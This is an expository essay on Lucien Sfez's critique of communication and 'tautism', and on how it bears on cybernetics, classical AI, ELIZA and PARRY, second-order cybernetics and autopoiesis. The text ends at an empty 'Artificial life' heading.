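# Lucien Sfez on cybernetics, cognitive science and machine models of mind

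## Sfez's critique of communication and its main concepts

Lucien Sfez (1937–2018) was a French political theorist and a professor of political science at the University of Paris I. In *Critique de la communication* he argues that communication has become the ruling ideology of technically advanced societies, almost a religion. Much of his argument concerns fields that most readers would not think of as communication: cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things steer themselves by feedback; artificial intelligence; and cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others. Sfez calls these and related practices technologies of the mind (*technologies de l'esprit*) and puts them at the centre of his critique, ahead of the press and television.

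Sfez had already made his name among political scientists with *Critique de la décision* (1973) when he turned to communication in mid-career. In a review of *Politique, communication et technologies*, a volume of essays in Sfez's honour, Miège (2007) dates the turn to 1984, after a stay in California. The turn had roots in Sfez's earlier studies of urban planning, where he found that participants in a decision fail to understand one another because each speaks in the code of their own post. Somebody has to translate, and the translation can go wrong in unforeseen ways. Sfez called this idea the *surcode* and later extended it to communication in general.

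Seuil published the 392-page *Critique de la communication* in 1988. Sfez then reworked the whole book, and the 1990 edition has 520 pages. Some of his material is American, including a form of "quick therapy" whose workings he followed with B. Shaw and Werner Erhard. A pocket version, *La communication* (1991), had reached its tenth edition by 2020, two years after his death. Its chapters follow the same scheme as the larger book, and machine models of mind appear in all of them. Sfez covers artificial intelligence in the chapter on representation, connectionism (modelling the mind with networks of simple, adjustable units) in the chapter on expression, and cognitive science in the chapter on confusion.

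### The communication ideology

Sfez starts from the historical claim, made in his 1996 Rio de Janeiro lecture *Informação, saber e comunicação*, that people have never talked so much about communication as in a society that no longer knows how to communicate with itself. He argues that democratic Athens did not discuss the topic because *philia*, political friendship, already held the city together. Christian societies, which had their own bond, did not discuss it either. Modern societies have lost God, History, and figures such as Equality and the Nation as means of unification, while technology and specialised analysis have split them into compartments. Communication is an attempt to reconnect these compartments, but it does so by technical means, so technology is offered as the remedy for a division it helped to cause.

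Sfez sees the phrase "communication society" as a symptom of this. Every society communicates, so the name identifies only a society and doesn't describe how its members deal with one another.

Sfez shows most clearly what people expect from the cure in a talk published in English, *From the World of Communication to the Utopia of the Body* (1995), where he matches each term of the French republican motto with a technical substitute. Equality becomes access to information for everybody. Liberty becomes interactivity, the freedom to intervene in what the machines do. Fraternity becomes conviviality, a word that in French also covers user-friendliness. These substitutions turn political demands that people used to fight over into things that engineers can deliver. Durand (2009), in *Pathologies sociales de la communication*, counts Sfez among the early critics of this construction and gives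 a political example. When a European referendum fails or a reform meets resistance, editorialists and decision-makers blame a "communication deficit", as if nobody could have understood the proposal and still disliked it.

Sfez also has an argument that does not depend on history. The ideology assumes an unbroken chain from information to knowledge to communication, and he thinks the chain breaks at each link. Collecting documents is only the beginning of research. At some point researchers have to stop, discard some of the documents and put the rest in order, or they will be overwhelmed. Listeners, in turn, can interpret a message only by drawing on a language and background knowledge they already have, so communication cannot create from nothing the knowledge it depends on. Sending everyone the same information would therefore not give everyone the same knowledge, however good the network.

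That argument seems sound, but the story about Athens is weaker. In *Transtorno do espectro autista e tautismo*, the Brazilian information scientists Debetto and Saldanha (2023) point out that anxiety about what a medium does to truth goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where the medium is writing. Plato was an Athenian, so one of the oldest complaints about communication came from the city that Sfez presents as untroubled by it.

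In 1995 Sfez thought the communication ideology had passed its peak and was giving way to a utopia of perfect health, built on genetics and ecology. A year later in Rio, he described the communication policy of every nation as an absolute evil. The two statements are more compatible than they seem, because he holds that a dominant ideology fades once it has succeeded and turned from a project into a fact. People may therefore live in a connected world even though the idea no longer excites them.

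### Representation, expression and confusion

Sfez's first definition of communication is representation, and his image for it is the billiard ball. One ball strikes another and passes on its motion, but the two remain separate. On this view, communication links separate parties through signs that stand for something else. In a review of the Spanish edition, *Crítica de la comunicación* (1995), Sierra connects the billiard ball with Descartes, for whom a thinking subject knows an external world through ideas that represent it. In this picture, a machine is an instrument that people do things *with*, and Sfez stresses that the distance leaves both the person and reality intact.

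The second definition of communication is expression, in which the parties already belong to a whole and communicate from within it. Sfez's image for it is the Creatura, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for the world of living things. Its philosopher is Spinoza, who held that particular things are expressions of a single substance and cannot exist outside it. Sfez's examples are the public festival as Rousseau imagined it, workers' self-management, and experimental theatre in which actors and spectators mix. Each person gives something of themselves to the group but keeps a private individuality.

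Sfez argues that representation and expression each go wrong when left alone, and that each can supply what the other lacks. Representation tends to pile signs on signs until they have little to do with the people they stand for. Expression without rules ends in chaos. So a festival needs some ritual, and a political programme needs some image of a shared life to convince anyone. When an elected assembly drifts away from the voters, for example, a national commemoration may remind its members whom they are there for. The commemoration can do this only because it differs from the vote. If the deputies treated the cheering crowd as a mandate, the commemoration could no longer correct them. Sfez therefore insists on keeping an outside and an inside.

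Greek tragedy is Sfez's model of how representation and expression work together. The actors represented Antigone or Oedipus. At the same time, because they stood close to the audience, their bodies expressed something to which the spectators responded physically, with pity and fear. Yet the spectators knew they were at a play and could applaud or boo.

Confusion, the third definition, arises when people lose sight of the difference. Sfez illustrates it with Frankenstein's creature. Humans make the machine and then take themselves for its product, so producer and product endlessly change places. In her review, *Del tautismo y la comunicación en la era Frankenstein*, Pech Salvador says more bluntly that in the Frankenstein society the creature rules its creator entirely. In Sierra's reading, the billiard ball and the Creatura both end in solipsistic delirium. This roughly describes the present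 as Sfez sees it, but leaves out the self-correcting arrangement that he believes came before.

### Tautism

Sfez calls this confusion tautism (*tautisme*). He formed the word from tautology and autism, and intends it to suggest totality and even totalitarianism. Tautology makes repetition the only remaining test of truth ("if I repeat, I prove"). Autism, as he uses the word, means enclosure, in which the flow of messages shuts each person off from the others. Totality refers to a whole so complete that people inside it can no longer tell a part from the whole.

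He explains the mechanism through the example of a television viewer. Other people have chosen the camera angle, the moment and the commentary before the viewer sees anything. Because the picture is live and looks spontaneous, the viewer overlooks those choices and has the sense of being there, even of taking part. Sfez says the viewer then lends his or her own faculties to the machine, whether "social", televisual or computerised, and they return as though they came from a technological heaven. He compares this to the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's argument that human beings create God and then submit to him as their creator. He finds further support in Sherry Turkle's study of children and adults who credited their computers with a soul, beliefs and desires.

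His example of a papal visit to Poland shows how the loan might work. The crowd touched the Pope's robe, with the police close by and the Red Army not far off, while families around the world watched on television. Sfez accepts that the Poles shared a real communion, face to face, but says that the families shared one only with the spectacle, in imagination. On his account, the families' feeling comes from their own memories and beliefs, prompted by a well-chosen shot and a commentator's sentence. They then thank the broadcast for the feeling, as if it had given them what they had lent it.

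Sfez distinguishes first-degree realities from second-degree realities, which senders shape, and third-degree realities, which receivers shape in turn. Tautism is mistaking the shaped realities for first-degree reality and equating that reality with raw data, "as if these existed". He doubts, then, that anyone ever had unworked data, so he is not quite accusing the media of hiding the plain facts. In tautism, people lose awareness of how senders and receivers have shaped a message.

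The tautological side is easier to observe. Newspapers refer to television channels, the channels refer to themselves, and a single source such as CNN may feed them all, so five reports of an event can amount to one. One could check this by counting the independent sources behind a story. Sfez also says that opinion polls mostly create the event they are supposed to describe.

The inner side is much harder to check, as his example of recorded music shows. Stereo sound makes listeners feel that they are sitting in the middle of the orchestra, although engineers recorded the piece sequence by sequence. Sfez concedes that listeners know this, so their confusion cannot be an ordinary mistake that a reminder would correct. It has to be something more like a habit of responding as if nobody had arranged the sound. But Athenian audiences suffered with Antigone too, and Sfez considers that healthy.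 He relies on the closeness of the actors' bodies to distinguish the two cases, and it is not obvious that closeness is enough. Philippe Breton, one of the contributors whom Miège discusses, wonders whether tautism is a disorder of its period that people can escape by rebuilding a relation to representation; listeners who already know how the music was recorded have begun to do so.

Sfez's remedy is interpretation, or what he calls a politics of commentary. He takes it from the biblical quarrel between Moses, the man of scripture, who refuses images and ends up alone, and Aaron, who gives the people a golden calf to keep them. He thinks a healthy politics needs both brothers. But images now far outstrip commentary, and he wants the image to become a teaching aid again, one that people interpret in words each time it is repeated. Because commentators disagree, no single picture can pass for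 the whole. Pech Salvador objects that Sfez never says what a reader would need to interpret images this way, and the Rio lecture does leave the method open.

### Objections to the word and to the monster

Miège remarks that although the word "tautism" caught on with the public, its precise meaning is not well known. Debetto and Saldanha object to the word. Sfez said he did not mean autism in the clinical sense, but in the same lecture he defined it as a disease of self-imprisonment, in which a person feels no need to share thoughts or adapt them to those of others, and gave obsessive computer "hackers" as an example. Debetto and Saldanha trace that picture to the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who described autism in 1911 as a symptom of schizophrenia. Leo Kanner separated the two conditions in the 1940s, and Lorna Wing later helped widen autism into a spectrum. Researchers now treat it as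 a condition of mainly genetic origin that takes very different forms. Debetto and Saldanha argue that using "autistic" to mean "cut off from reality" leads readers to regard autistic people as incapable of reason and to discount what they know. They do not accuse Sfez of carelessness, since he used the definitions current when he wrote, but they think the harm persists.

The criticism is fair, but accepting it would change little in the theory, because nothing in the account of the viewer, or of news confirmed by its own repetition, depends on a claim about autism. The term "closed circuit" would convey much of the same meaning.

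Their other objection concerns the monster. A creature that escapes and overpowers its maker makes technology look autonomous, whereas companies and governments run digital systems in their own interests. This objection applies more to the image than to Sfez's analysis. Sfez gives the people who frame the picture a dominant role in television, and he is scathing about Aaron, who claims to have thrown the gold into the fire and seen a calf come out. He accuses Aaron of bad faith for forgetting that he made the calf. But a reader who remembers only Frankenstein could easily repeat Aaron's excuse on behalf of a broadcaster or a software firm. Miège makes a related objection to the whole theory. He argues that communication is both an ideology and a technique for managing society, rooted in the material structure of the economy, and that Sfez's thought stays in the realm of ideas.

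Debetto and Saldanha nonetheless call his argument coherent, important and relevant today. They agree with him that representation now dominates and that the intermediaries go unnoticed, and they see a similarity between tautism and the online "bubbles" that filters and algorithms maintain. They disagree with him about the death of communication, arguing that digital media create new forms of social life and new politics, and do not destroy meaning simply by being digital.

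## The mind as a rule-following computer: information theory, classical AI and therapy programs

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a theory of information that is a close scientific counterpart to Sfez's billiard ball. In this theory, the sender and receiver stay separate, and signals pass from one to the other. Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a line needs to carry messages reliably. The people who build a telephone line cannot know what its customers will talk about, so he left out content and measured only how hard the next signal is to guess.

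If a source produces signals with probabilities p, the average information per signal, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible signals. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each. The logarithm of 0.5 to base 2 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, and reporting a toss takes one yes-or-no answer. Now take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.14, and tails 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.33, which makes roughly 0.47 bits. Heads is what everyone expects anyway, so a good code can report a thousand tosses in about 470 binary digits.

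H does not depend on what heads and tails stand for, so it is the same whether the toss decides if a fleet sails or who washes the dishes. A page of random letters has a higher H than a page of Montaigne because the letters are harder to predict. Warren Weaver, whose commentary appeared with Shannon's theory in book form in 1949, distinguished the technical problem of transmitting signals from the problems of conveying a meaning and influencing the receiver. Shannon's formula deals only with the technical problem. This agrees with Sfez's argument that sending people information does not give them knowledge, but Shannon never said that it did.

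### Wiener's feedback loop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had taught Shannon, published *Cybernetics* in the same year. *La nueva comunicación* (2020) contrasts Shannon's linear model, which shows the influence of the telephone company, with Wiener's circular one. In feedback, a system measures the result of its action and uses that measurement to adjust its next action.

A helmsman whose ship is 10 degrees off course turns the wheel, checks the compass and turns again. If each turn removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then 2.5. But if each turn corrects by two and a half times the error, the ship ends up 15 degrees off course on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the first, and the swings keep growing. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow compared such swings with the tremor of patients with a damaged cerebellum,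 whose hands overshoot the glass they are reaching for. They thought purposeful behaviour in animals and machines might have the same explanation.

Sfez's billiard-ball image fits Wiener's feedback loop poorly, because the ball never comes back to correct the cue. But an automatic pilot only holds a course that someone outside the loop has chosen, and in that respect it remains an instrument that people do things with.

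### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer seminar at Dartmouth College in 1956. Shannon was one of its organisers, and *L'intelligence artificielle et sa place dans les sciences de la cognition* finds a strong tie between computing and experimental psychology in the make-up of the group. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who took part, had an early success with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of elementary logic. It manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called classical AI.

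One of the program's short proofs started from the axiom "(p or p) implies p". One rule allowed the program to replace a letter with another expression throughout, so it replaced p with "not-p" and obtained "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". Since "A implies B" is defined as "not-A or B", it could then rewrite the part in brackets to get "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", the theorem to be proved. None of these steps depended on what p stood for. The hard part was choosing among the possible rewritings, whose number explodes as a proof gets longer, so Newell and Simon gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one.

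In 1958 they concluded from this sort of work that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create", as an essay in The New York Review of Books recalled a quarter of a century later. Goubet (2001) describes cognitivism, the conception of mind that grew out of their work, as a particularly radical one in which thinking is computation over symbols and the computer is a literal model of it.

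The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) attacked a similar step in Simon's comparison of people with ants. An ant's path across a beach looks complicated, but Simon suggested that most of the complexity comes from the beach and that the ant, as a behaving system, is simple. He added that the complexity of the ant's cells is irrelevant to this hypothesis. Weizenbaum accepted simplification itself, but objected that scientists first distort reality on purpose and then treat the distortion as a complete account.

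Sfez seems to have a related worry about AI, which he places directly after the billiard ball in his chapter on representation. Sierra's review, *Crítica de la comunicación*, names Simon and Newell as the AI researchers he discusses. In a passage that Pech Salvador quotes, Sfez says that computation, taken as the universal process of thought, now serves the individual as an almost moral guide. Bachimont (1993), in *Nature, Culture et Artefacture*, notes a lasting ambiguity over whether AI is a science of the mind or a technology that helps psychologists run their models. As a technology, AI would keep the distance that Sfez values in representation. His objection applies when researchers offer it as an account of all thinking and other people then measure themselves against it.

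That is an objection to how people use Newell and Simon's theory, which could be true even if its admirers treat it as a moral guide. To show that it is false, Sfez would have to identify a kind of thinking that symbol manipulation cannot reproduce.

There is less evidence of what Sfez thought about Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. The bookseller Casa del Libro's description of the Spanish edition lists "the utopias of Minsky and MIT" among its subjects, together with expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules), and calls the book a critique of communication as a technological utopia. It doesn't give Sfez's argument about Minsky. Minsky gave some grounds for the label "utopias" when he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. He was wrong about the date, and the programs that now do much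 of what he hoped for mostly learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote.

### Robot psychiatry

In the table of contents of *La communication*, Sfez follows the section on AI with one called "La psychiatrie robotique". He names no programs in the heading, but two famous ones fit it: Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which played a therapist, and Kenneth Colby's PARRY, which played a patient.

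Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who often repeated a client's words as a question. *Talking Cure* includes a sample conversation from Weizenbaum that makes the method easy to reconstruct. The client types "You are not very aggressive" and, after a comma, adds a suspicion about what ELIZA wants to hide. The program finds the keyword "you are", drops everything after the comma, and adds the words that follow the keyword to the stock opening "What makes you think I am" to form a question. It also changes "my" and "me" to "your" and "you".

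ELIZA's most impressive reply in the conversation uses another trick. The client, who has been talking about a frightened father, types the word "Bullies". ELIZA returns a question about whether this has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program found no keyword in "Bullies", so it retrieved an earlier phrase that had contained "my" and attached it to a stock opening. Readers may see a therapist connecting the two men, but they make that connection themselves.

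Moro Hernández has compared ELIZA's language engine with psycholinguists' models of speech, including one by Willem Levelt. In Levelt's model a speaker first decides what to say and then finds words for it, whereas ELIZA produces words without the first step.

The idea of a computer therapist was only partly Weizenbaum's. Slater points out in *Chatbots* that ELIZA owed a good deal to Colby, a psychoanalyst turned computer scientist who had published on the subject several years earlier. Colby later built PARRY to simulate paranoid thinking. The program kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when an interviewer touched on a sensitive subject such as the Mafia. At high levels it gave hostile or evasive answers. Unlike ELIZA, PARRY had an internal state that changed over the conversation and represented a condition of mind.

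Colby wanted to know whether specialists could tell the simulation from the illness. For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972), he and his colleagues sent 100 psychiatrists the transcripts of two interviews, one with a patient and one with PARRY, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The researchers put the same question to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right, so both groups did about as well as if they had guessed.

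This result is striking but limited. With only 41 answers, the psychiatrists' true rate of success could plausibly lie between 36 and 66 per cent. The judges could not ask their own questions, and paranoia is easy to imitate because a reply that misses the point can pass for suspicion. Colby showed that a transcript may not contain enough information to distinguish a patient from a model of one, but this does not establish that PARRY felt fear.

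Weizenbaum came to reject computer therapy altogether. According to 99% Invisible, he objected to the idea that code could capture anything as intimate as therapy, and argued that nobody should automate work that calls for human compassion. A better program might refute the first objection, but it would have no bearing on whether a person in distress is owed another person's compassion. Colby, by contrast, supported computer therapy and later produced a program called "Overcoming Depression".

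### Sfez against Habermas and Ellul

Because of programs like these, Sfez was impatient with critics of communication who wrote only about the press and television. His main example is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguishes actions aimed at understanding from those aimed at success. For Habermas, understanding depends on a background of customs and assumptions that speakers share without noticing, and technical media increasingly take its place. Sfez admires the detail of this analysis but distrusts its oppositions, such as those between understanding and success and between manipulator and manipulated. He thinks they rest on an old dream that human beings will finally be reconciled.

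He also complains that Habermas says nothing about AI, cognitive science or the new psychotherapies. If communication holds society together, Sfez argues, a theory of communication must cover the technologies of the mind, and anyone who stops at the mass media mistakes a part for the whole. The complaint is fair, but Habermas's theory has more to offer here than Sfez allows. In a conversation with ELIZA, for example, the human supplies all of the background that two speakers would normally share.

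Sfez thinks the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who saw technology as a system that absorbs everything around it, misunderstood computers. Ellul held that binary machines shut out dialectical thought, and Sfez replies that he confused the code inside the machine with the much richer languages people use to work with it. Ellul also held that a computer only carries out a program humans have imposed on it, so it can only reproduce the past, while a person can decide to break with it. Sfez calls the idea of the imposed program both true and false. He says that computers do not "think", despite what a few simple minds believe, but that they take unpredictable and often random paths, and their accidents can combine with human ones and stimulate reflection.

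A mathematical result from 2026 is a good test of this position. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2", describes the AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that it is exactly 9/4. This means that about n^2.25 operations are enough for very large tables, and no method can use fewer. By Maier's account, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently. The November paper adds the lower bound, and the exponent has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

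Sfez was right to disagree with Ellul about unpredictability. The machine produced 9/4, when many researchers had expected 2. It also stimulated human reflection, since mathematicians began working on its method. If anything, Sfez was too cautious, because he expected computers to prompt human discoveries, and here the computer's output was the discovery.

The AI was still running software that people had written, as Ellul could reply, but this proves less than he supposed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. Even when a machine follows its instructions exactly, with no randomness, its programmer may have no way of knowing what it will do, so "true and false at the same time" is a reasonable verdict on the imposed program.

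Lean cannot establish whether the AI thought. It checks that each line follows from earlier ones, and it would accept the same proof from a professor or from someone who typed it by chance. If thinking means finding and justifying something that nobody knew, then the AI thought, and Sfez was wrong to deny that computers can. If thinking requires some grasp of what the symbols mean, or some experience of working on a problem, then a correct proof alone cannot show whether its author thought, whether that author is an AI or a human.

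### Dupuy's history of cybernetics

Turing's theorem is also central to a history of cybernetics by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, whose argument Havelange (1995) sets out in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*. Dupuy traces the ideas, with their misunderstandings and missed chances, and does not explain them by the scientists' social circumstances. He draws mostly on the proceedings of the Macy conferences, where the cyberneticians met between 1946 and 1953.

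Dupuy argues that the idea of the mind as a machine came before the computer, the reverse of the usual story. Logicians of the 1930s first turned reasoning into a mechanical procedure, and Turing described a universal machine that could imitate any other. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied this to the brain. Their idealised neuron fires only when enough of its inputs are active. With two inputs, a threshold of two gives the logical "and", while a threshold of one gives "or". Networks of such neurons could, in principle, do the work of a logical machine. John von Neumann later presented his design for the computer, in which instructions and data have the same form. *Die Maschine auf der Couch* traces the idea of intelligence behind ELIZA and PARRY back to the same paper by McCulloch and Pitts.

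This chronology does not fit Sfez's criticism well. As Pech Salvador reports his view, cognitive science models the brain on the computer and forgets that human beings devised the computer's schemes. But in Dupuy's account, the cyberneticians had no finished computer to copy. They wanted to mechanise the human being rather than humanise the machine, and McCulloch, at least, knew that his work left little room for a conscious subject in charge of its thoughts. Sfez's criticism better fits a later period, when, according to Dupuy, philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew on Newell and Simon and took the comparison of the brain with a computer literally.

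Dupuy admires cybernetics but judges that it failed, because it never connected with biology, psychology and the social sciences, although it had the formal means to do so. He also thinks its metaphors spread further than its science. In a passage that *L'intelligence artificielle et sa place dans les sciences de la cognition* cites, he traces them from molecular biology to Jacques Lacan's rereading of Freud. Sfez would have agreed about the metaphors, but Dupuy can identify the theorem or model each one came from, and so can judge where it goes wrong.

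Havelange herself criticises Dupuy for trusting formal models too much and gradually treating knowing, formalising, modelling and simulating as one activity. Mathematical symbols had meanings before David Hilbert and, later, the Bourbaki group of French mathematicians removed those meanings, and she doubts that a science of the mind can start from symbols without them. Her point also applies to the Logic Theorist, since somebody had to understand "implies" before Newell and Simon could turn its definition into a rule for rewriting.

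## The mind as a self-organising system: second-order cybernetics and neural networks

Cybernetics and artificial intelligence separated in the 1960s. Drawing on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Vidales (2025) writes in *Thinking and theorizing communication in the context of AI* that researchers interested in life stayed with cybernetics, while those interested in mind moved to symbolic computing. Sfez divides his chapters in roughly the same way, with classical AI under representation and the theorists who took living things as their model under expression.

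### Bateson and the Palo Alto school

Sfez's image for expression, the Creatura, is one of a pair of terms that Bateson took from Carl Jung. The Pleroma is the world of forces and impacts, and the Creatura is the world in which differences have effects. A kicked stone moves with energy from the kick, while a kicked dog moves with energy from its food and may run or bite. In the Creatura, even something that never happened can be a cause, as when an unwritten letter provokes an angry phone call.

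Bateson located mind in whole circuits rather than separating it from matter. A man felling a tree aims each stroke by the cut the last one left, so Bateson counted the tree, the axe and the man as parts of one mental process. Wittezaele (2006) quotes a passage in which Bateson groups the separation of mind and matter with Descartes' coordinates and "I think, therefore I am", and complains that together the three tore the idea of the universe to pieces.

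Therapists in Palo Alto, California, applied this thinking to families. In an example from Paul Watzlawick and his colleagues, a wife nags because her husband withdraws, and he withdraws because she nags. Each sees their own behaviour as a response, so the therapist tries to change the exchange instead of looking for a culprit. The group also studied paradoxical orders such as "Be spontaneous!", which people cannot follow because acting on an order is not spontaneous.

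Sfez distrusts this kind of circularity. In passages that Pech Salvador quotes, he describes part and whole as containing each other, so that one can slide from the individual to society and back. He calls paradox the symptom of a crisis in which people who fail to resolve it lose their identity. If he had the Palo Alto therapists in mind, this is a little unfair, because they resolved such paradoxes by commenting on the exchange from outside it, and Sfez also wants to preserve an outside position.

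### Observers and noise

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist at the University of Illinois, wanted cybernetics to treat the observer as part of the feedback system being studied, an approach called second-order cybernetics. An engineer can record a room's temperature without becoming part of the thermostat, but a therapist who asks a family why they quarrel has already changed the quarrel. The approach suited therapists well, although according to an account of von Foerster's career in *Las semillas de la cibernética* (1991), they took up his ideas only after a conference in Palo Alto in 1978.

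Self-organisation is the rise of order in a system without a plan imposed from outside. Von Foerster, in *Sur les systèmes auto-organisateurs et leurs environnements*, a lecture from 1959, begins by worrying about offending the organisers of a conference on the subject. He had reason to worry, because he went on to argue that no system becomes more orderly entirely by itself. It has to draw energy and order from its surroundings. He measured order as

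R = 1 − H / H_max

where H is Shannon's measure of unpredictability and H_max is the highest value H could take. R is 0 when anything may happen and 1 when everything is predictable, and a system organises itself for as long as R rises.

Von Foerster illustrated what he called "order from noise" using a box of small cubes with magnetised faces. When somebody shakes the box at random, the cubes stick together wherever their faces attract, and eventually form a structure that nobody designed. The shaking moves the cubes, and the magnets determine which chance contacts last.

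The French biologist Henri Atlan gave noise a more positive value. Errors in a signal between two parts of a system reduce the information transmitted, but they increase the variety an observer finds in the whole. Suppose one part of a cell passes a yes-or-no signal, worth 1 bit, to another. If the copy is perfect, an observer of both parts finds only 1 bit, because the second part repeats the first. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, the errors carry about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Only about 0.53 bits then get through, but the observer finds about 1.47 bits of variety across both parts.

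A duplicated gene shows how a cell might benefit from noise. One copy keeps its original function while mutations alter the other, which may acquire a new one. Without the spare copy, the same mutation could be fatal. Atlan's calculation gives 1.47 bits in either case, so it explains how noise can add variety but not when that variety is useful.

### The living cell

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had a stricter idea of what makes a system living, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. According to Poyser's *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, publishers abroad rejected their 1971 text, and the University of Chile published it in Spanish in 1973.

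Ibáñez (2005), in *De la Célula a la Mente*, sets out Varela's conditions. The system must have a semi-permeable molecular boundary. A network of reactions inside the boundary must produce the boundary's components, and the boundary must maintain the conditions the reactions need.

A bacterium meets all of them. It takes in sugar, and its enzymes break the sugar down and use the energy and carbon to build fatty molecules, among other things. The fatty molecules replace worn-out ones in the membrane, which keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. If the membrane burst, the enzymes would drift apart and stop producing new membrane. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, and somebody else has to build the factory.

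Maturana and Varela called this circle of production the cell's organisation, and they called the molecules that carry it out at a given moment the cell's structure. A cell can replace almost all its molecules and remain the same cell, but it dies if the circle breaks.

They also held that such a system has no inputs or outputs, in the sense that an outside event only disturbs the cell, and the cell's own structure determines what happens next. Matter and energy still pass through the membrane. Poyser repeats Varela's example of sucrose, which has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive.

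### Closure and its remedies

If everything a cell or a brain does follows from its own structure, it is hard to see how it could learn about the world, or how two such systems could communicate. The Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten, whose criticism Whitaker (1995) reviews, traced autopoiesis back to Leibniz's monads, minds that have no windows. Sfez evidently saw a problem too, since he headed his section "Self-organisation: closure and remedies". He does not name the remedies in the heading, but the review *Crítica de la comunicación* lists von Foerster, Maturana and Varela, who each had an answer, among the theorists he covers.

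Maturana and Varela's answer was structural coupling, in which two systems that keep disturbing each other change over time in ways that fit. After months of walks, a dog goes to the door when its owner picks up the lead, and the owner picks up the lead when the dog gets restless. Nothing has passed from one to the other, and each still reacts according to its own structure. Varela added that he used "closure" in the mathematical sense, in which the whole numbers are closed under addition because the sum of two whole numbers is always a whole number. In a passage that Ibáñez quotes, Varela says it would be absurd to take the word to mean a lack of interaction.

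Von Foerster answered in the 1959 lecture with a story about a man in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real and that he imagines everyone else. The people he imagines resemble him, so he must allow them to make the same claim, which would make him a figment of their imagination. Von Foerster resolved this with a principle of relativity, which rejects any claim that two parties can each make separately but that cannot be true of both together. He admitted that nobody can prove the principle, so the man is free to reject it and keep regarding himself as the centre of the universe.

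Atlan and the sociologist Edgar Morin, by contrast, rejected closure and defended open systems. They drew on the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on patterns sustained by a steady flow of energy.

Structural coupling explains well enough how closed systems can coordinate, but not how they detect their own errors. Newspapers and television channels that react to one another all day are coupled as tightly as the dog and its owner, and they can still repeat the same mistake. Coupling therefore describes the closed circuit that worried Sfez as well as it describes a way out of it.

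Sfez does not seem to have thought these theories solved the problem. In his 1995 talk, he lists self-organisation, autopoiesis, paradox and the construction of reality among the notions that reflect a move away from hierarchy and moral will. He adds, with obvious irony, that this is supposed to be happiness. But he is commenting on the social use of these words, not on the biology.

Ibáñez does criticise the biology, because he considers two of Varela's positions incompatible. Varela classed living systems with structures that are open to their surroundings, such as the regular rolls that form in a pan of water heated from below and depend on the flow of heat. He also insisted that an autopoietic system takes in no information and keeps its organisation unchanged.

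In Shannon's sense of "information", the sugar in the water informs the bacterium, because knowing where the sugar is helps predict where the bacterium will swim. Maturana and Varela need only deny that the sugar already has a meaning when it reaches the bacterium. This removes most of the contradiction, but it also makes closure a much less surprising doctrine than it first appears.

### From cells to human groups

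The theory of self-organisation soon spread beyond biology. Esposito mentions a 1981 colloquium at Cerisy whose title ran "from physics to politics". Varela objected to some of these extensions. Schaer, in *Los puentes de la experiencia*, quotes a preface in which Varela calls it an abuse to turn the network of reactions into "interactions between persons" and the cell membrane into the edge of a human group.

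His reason, as Whitaker explains it, was that a cell's reactions make the molecules the cell consists of, whereas conversations do not make people. He was willing to call a society autonomous, meaning that its interactions sustain one another, but not autopoietic. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of society, since one communication does give rise to another, as a letter brings a reply. Whitaker complains that theories of this type keep the closure but leave out both the coupling and the people.

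The difference matters politically. Maturana and Varela held that an organism allows its parts, such as liver cells, very little independence, while a human society allows its members a great deal. Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who worked on a cybernetic system for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, nevertheless thought that institutions had an identity in the biological sense. Poyser asks where the boundary of an institution would be.

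Varela did not always keep to his own warning. Ibáñez quotes him as saying that it was clearly fruitful to connect autopoiesis, as a way of thinking about knowledge, with the nervous system and human communication. In a 1996 talk, published as *Approches de l'intentionnalité* (2015), Varela looked for a formal parallel between the emergence of cognition in living things and in society. One can compare the form of two processes without equating a social group with a cell, but readers might easily miss the distinction.

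The warning supports Sfez's suspicion of the social uses of self-organisation. It also applies to Sfez, who in his 1995 talk describes people remaking their bodies with biotechnology as a kind of autopoiesis "in the literal sense". Unlike a bacterium, a patient who chooses a genetic treatment depends on doctors, laboratories and a plan.

### Artificial life

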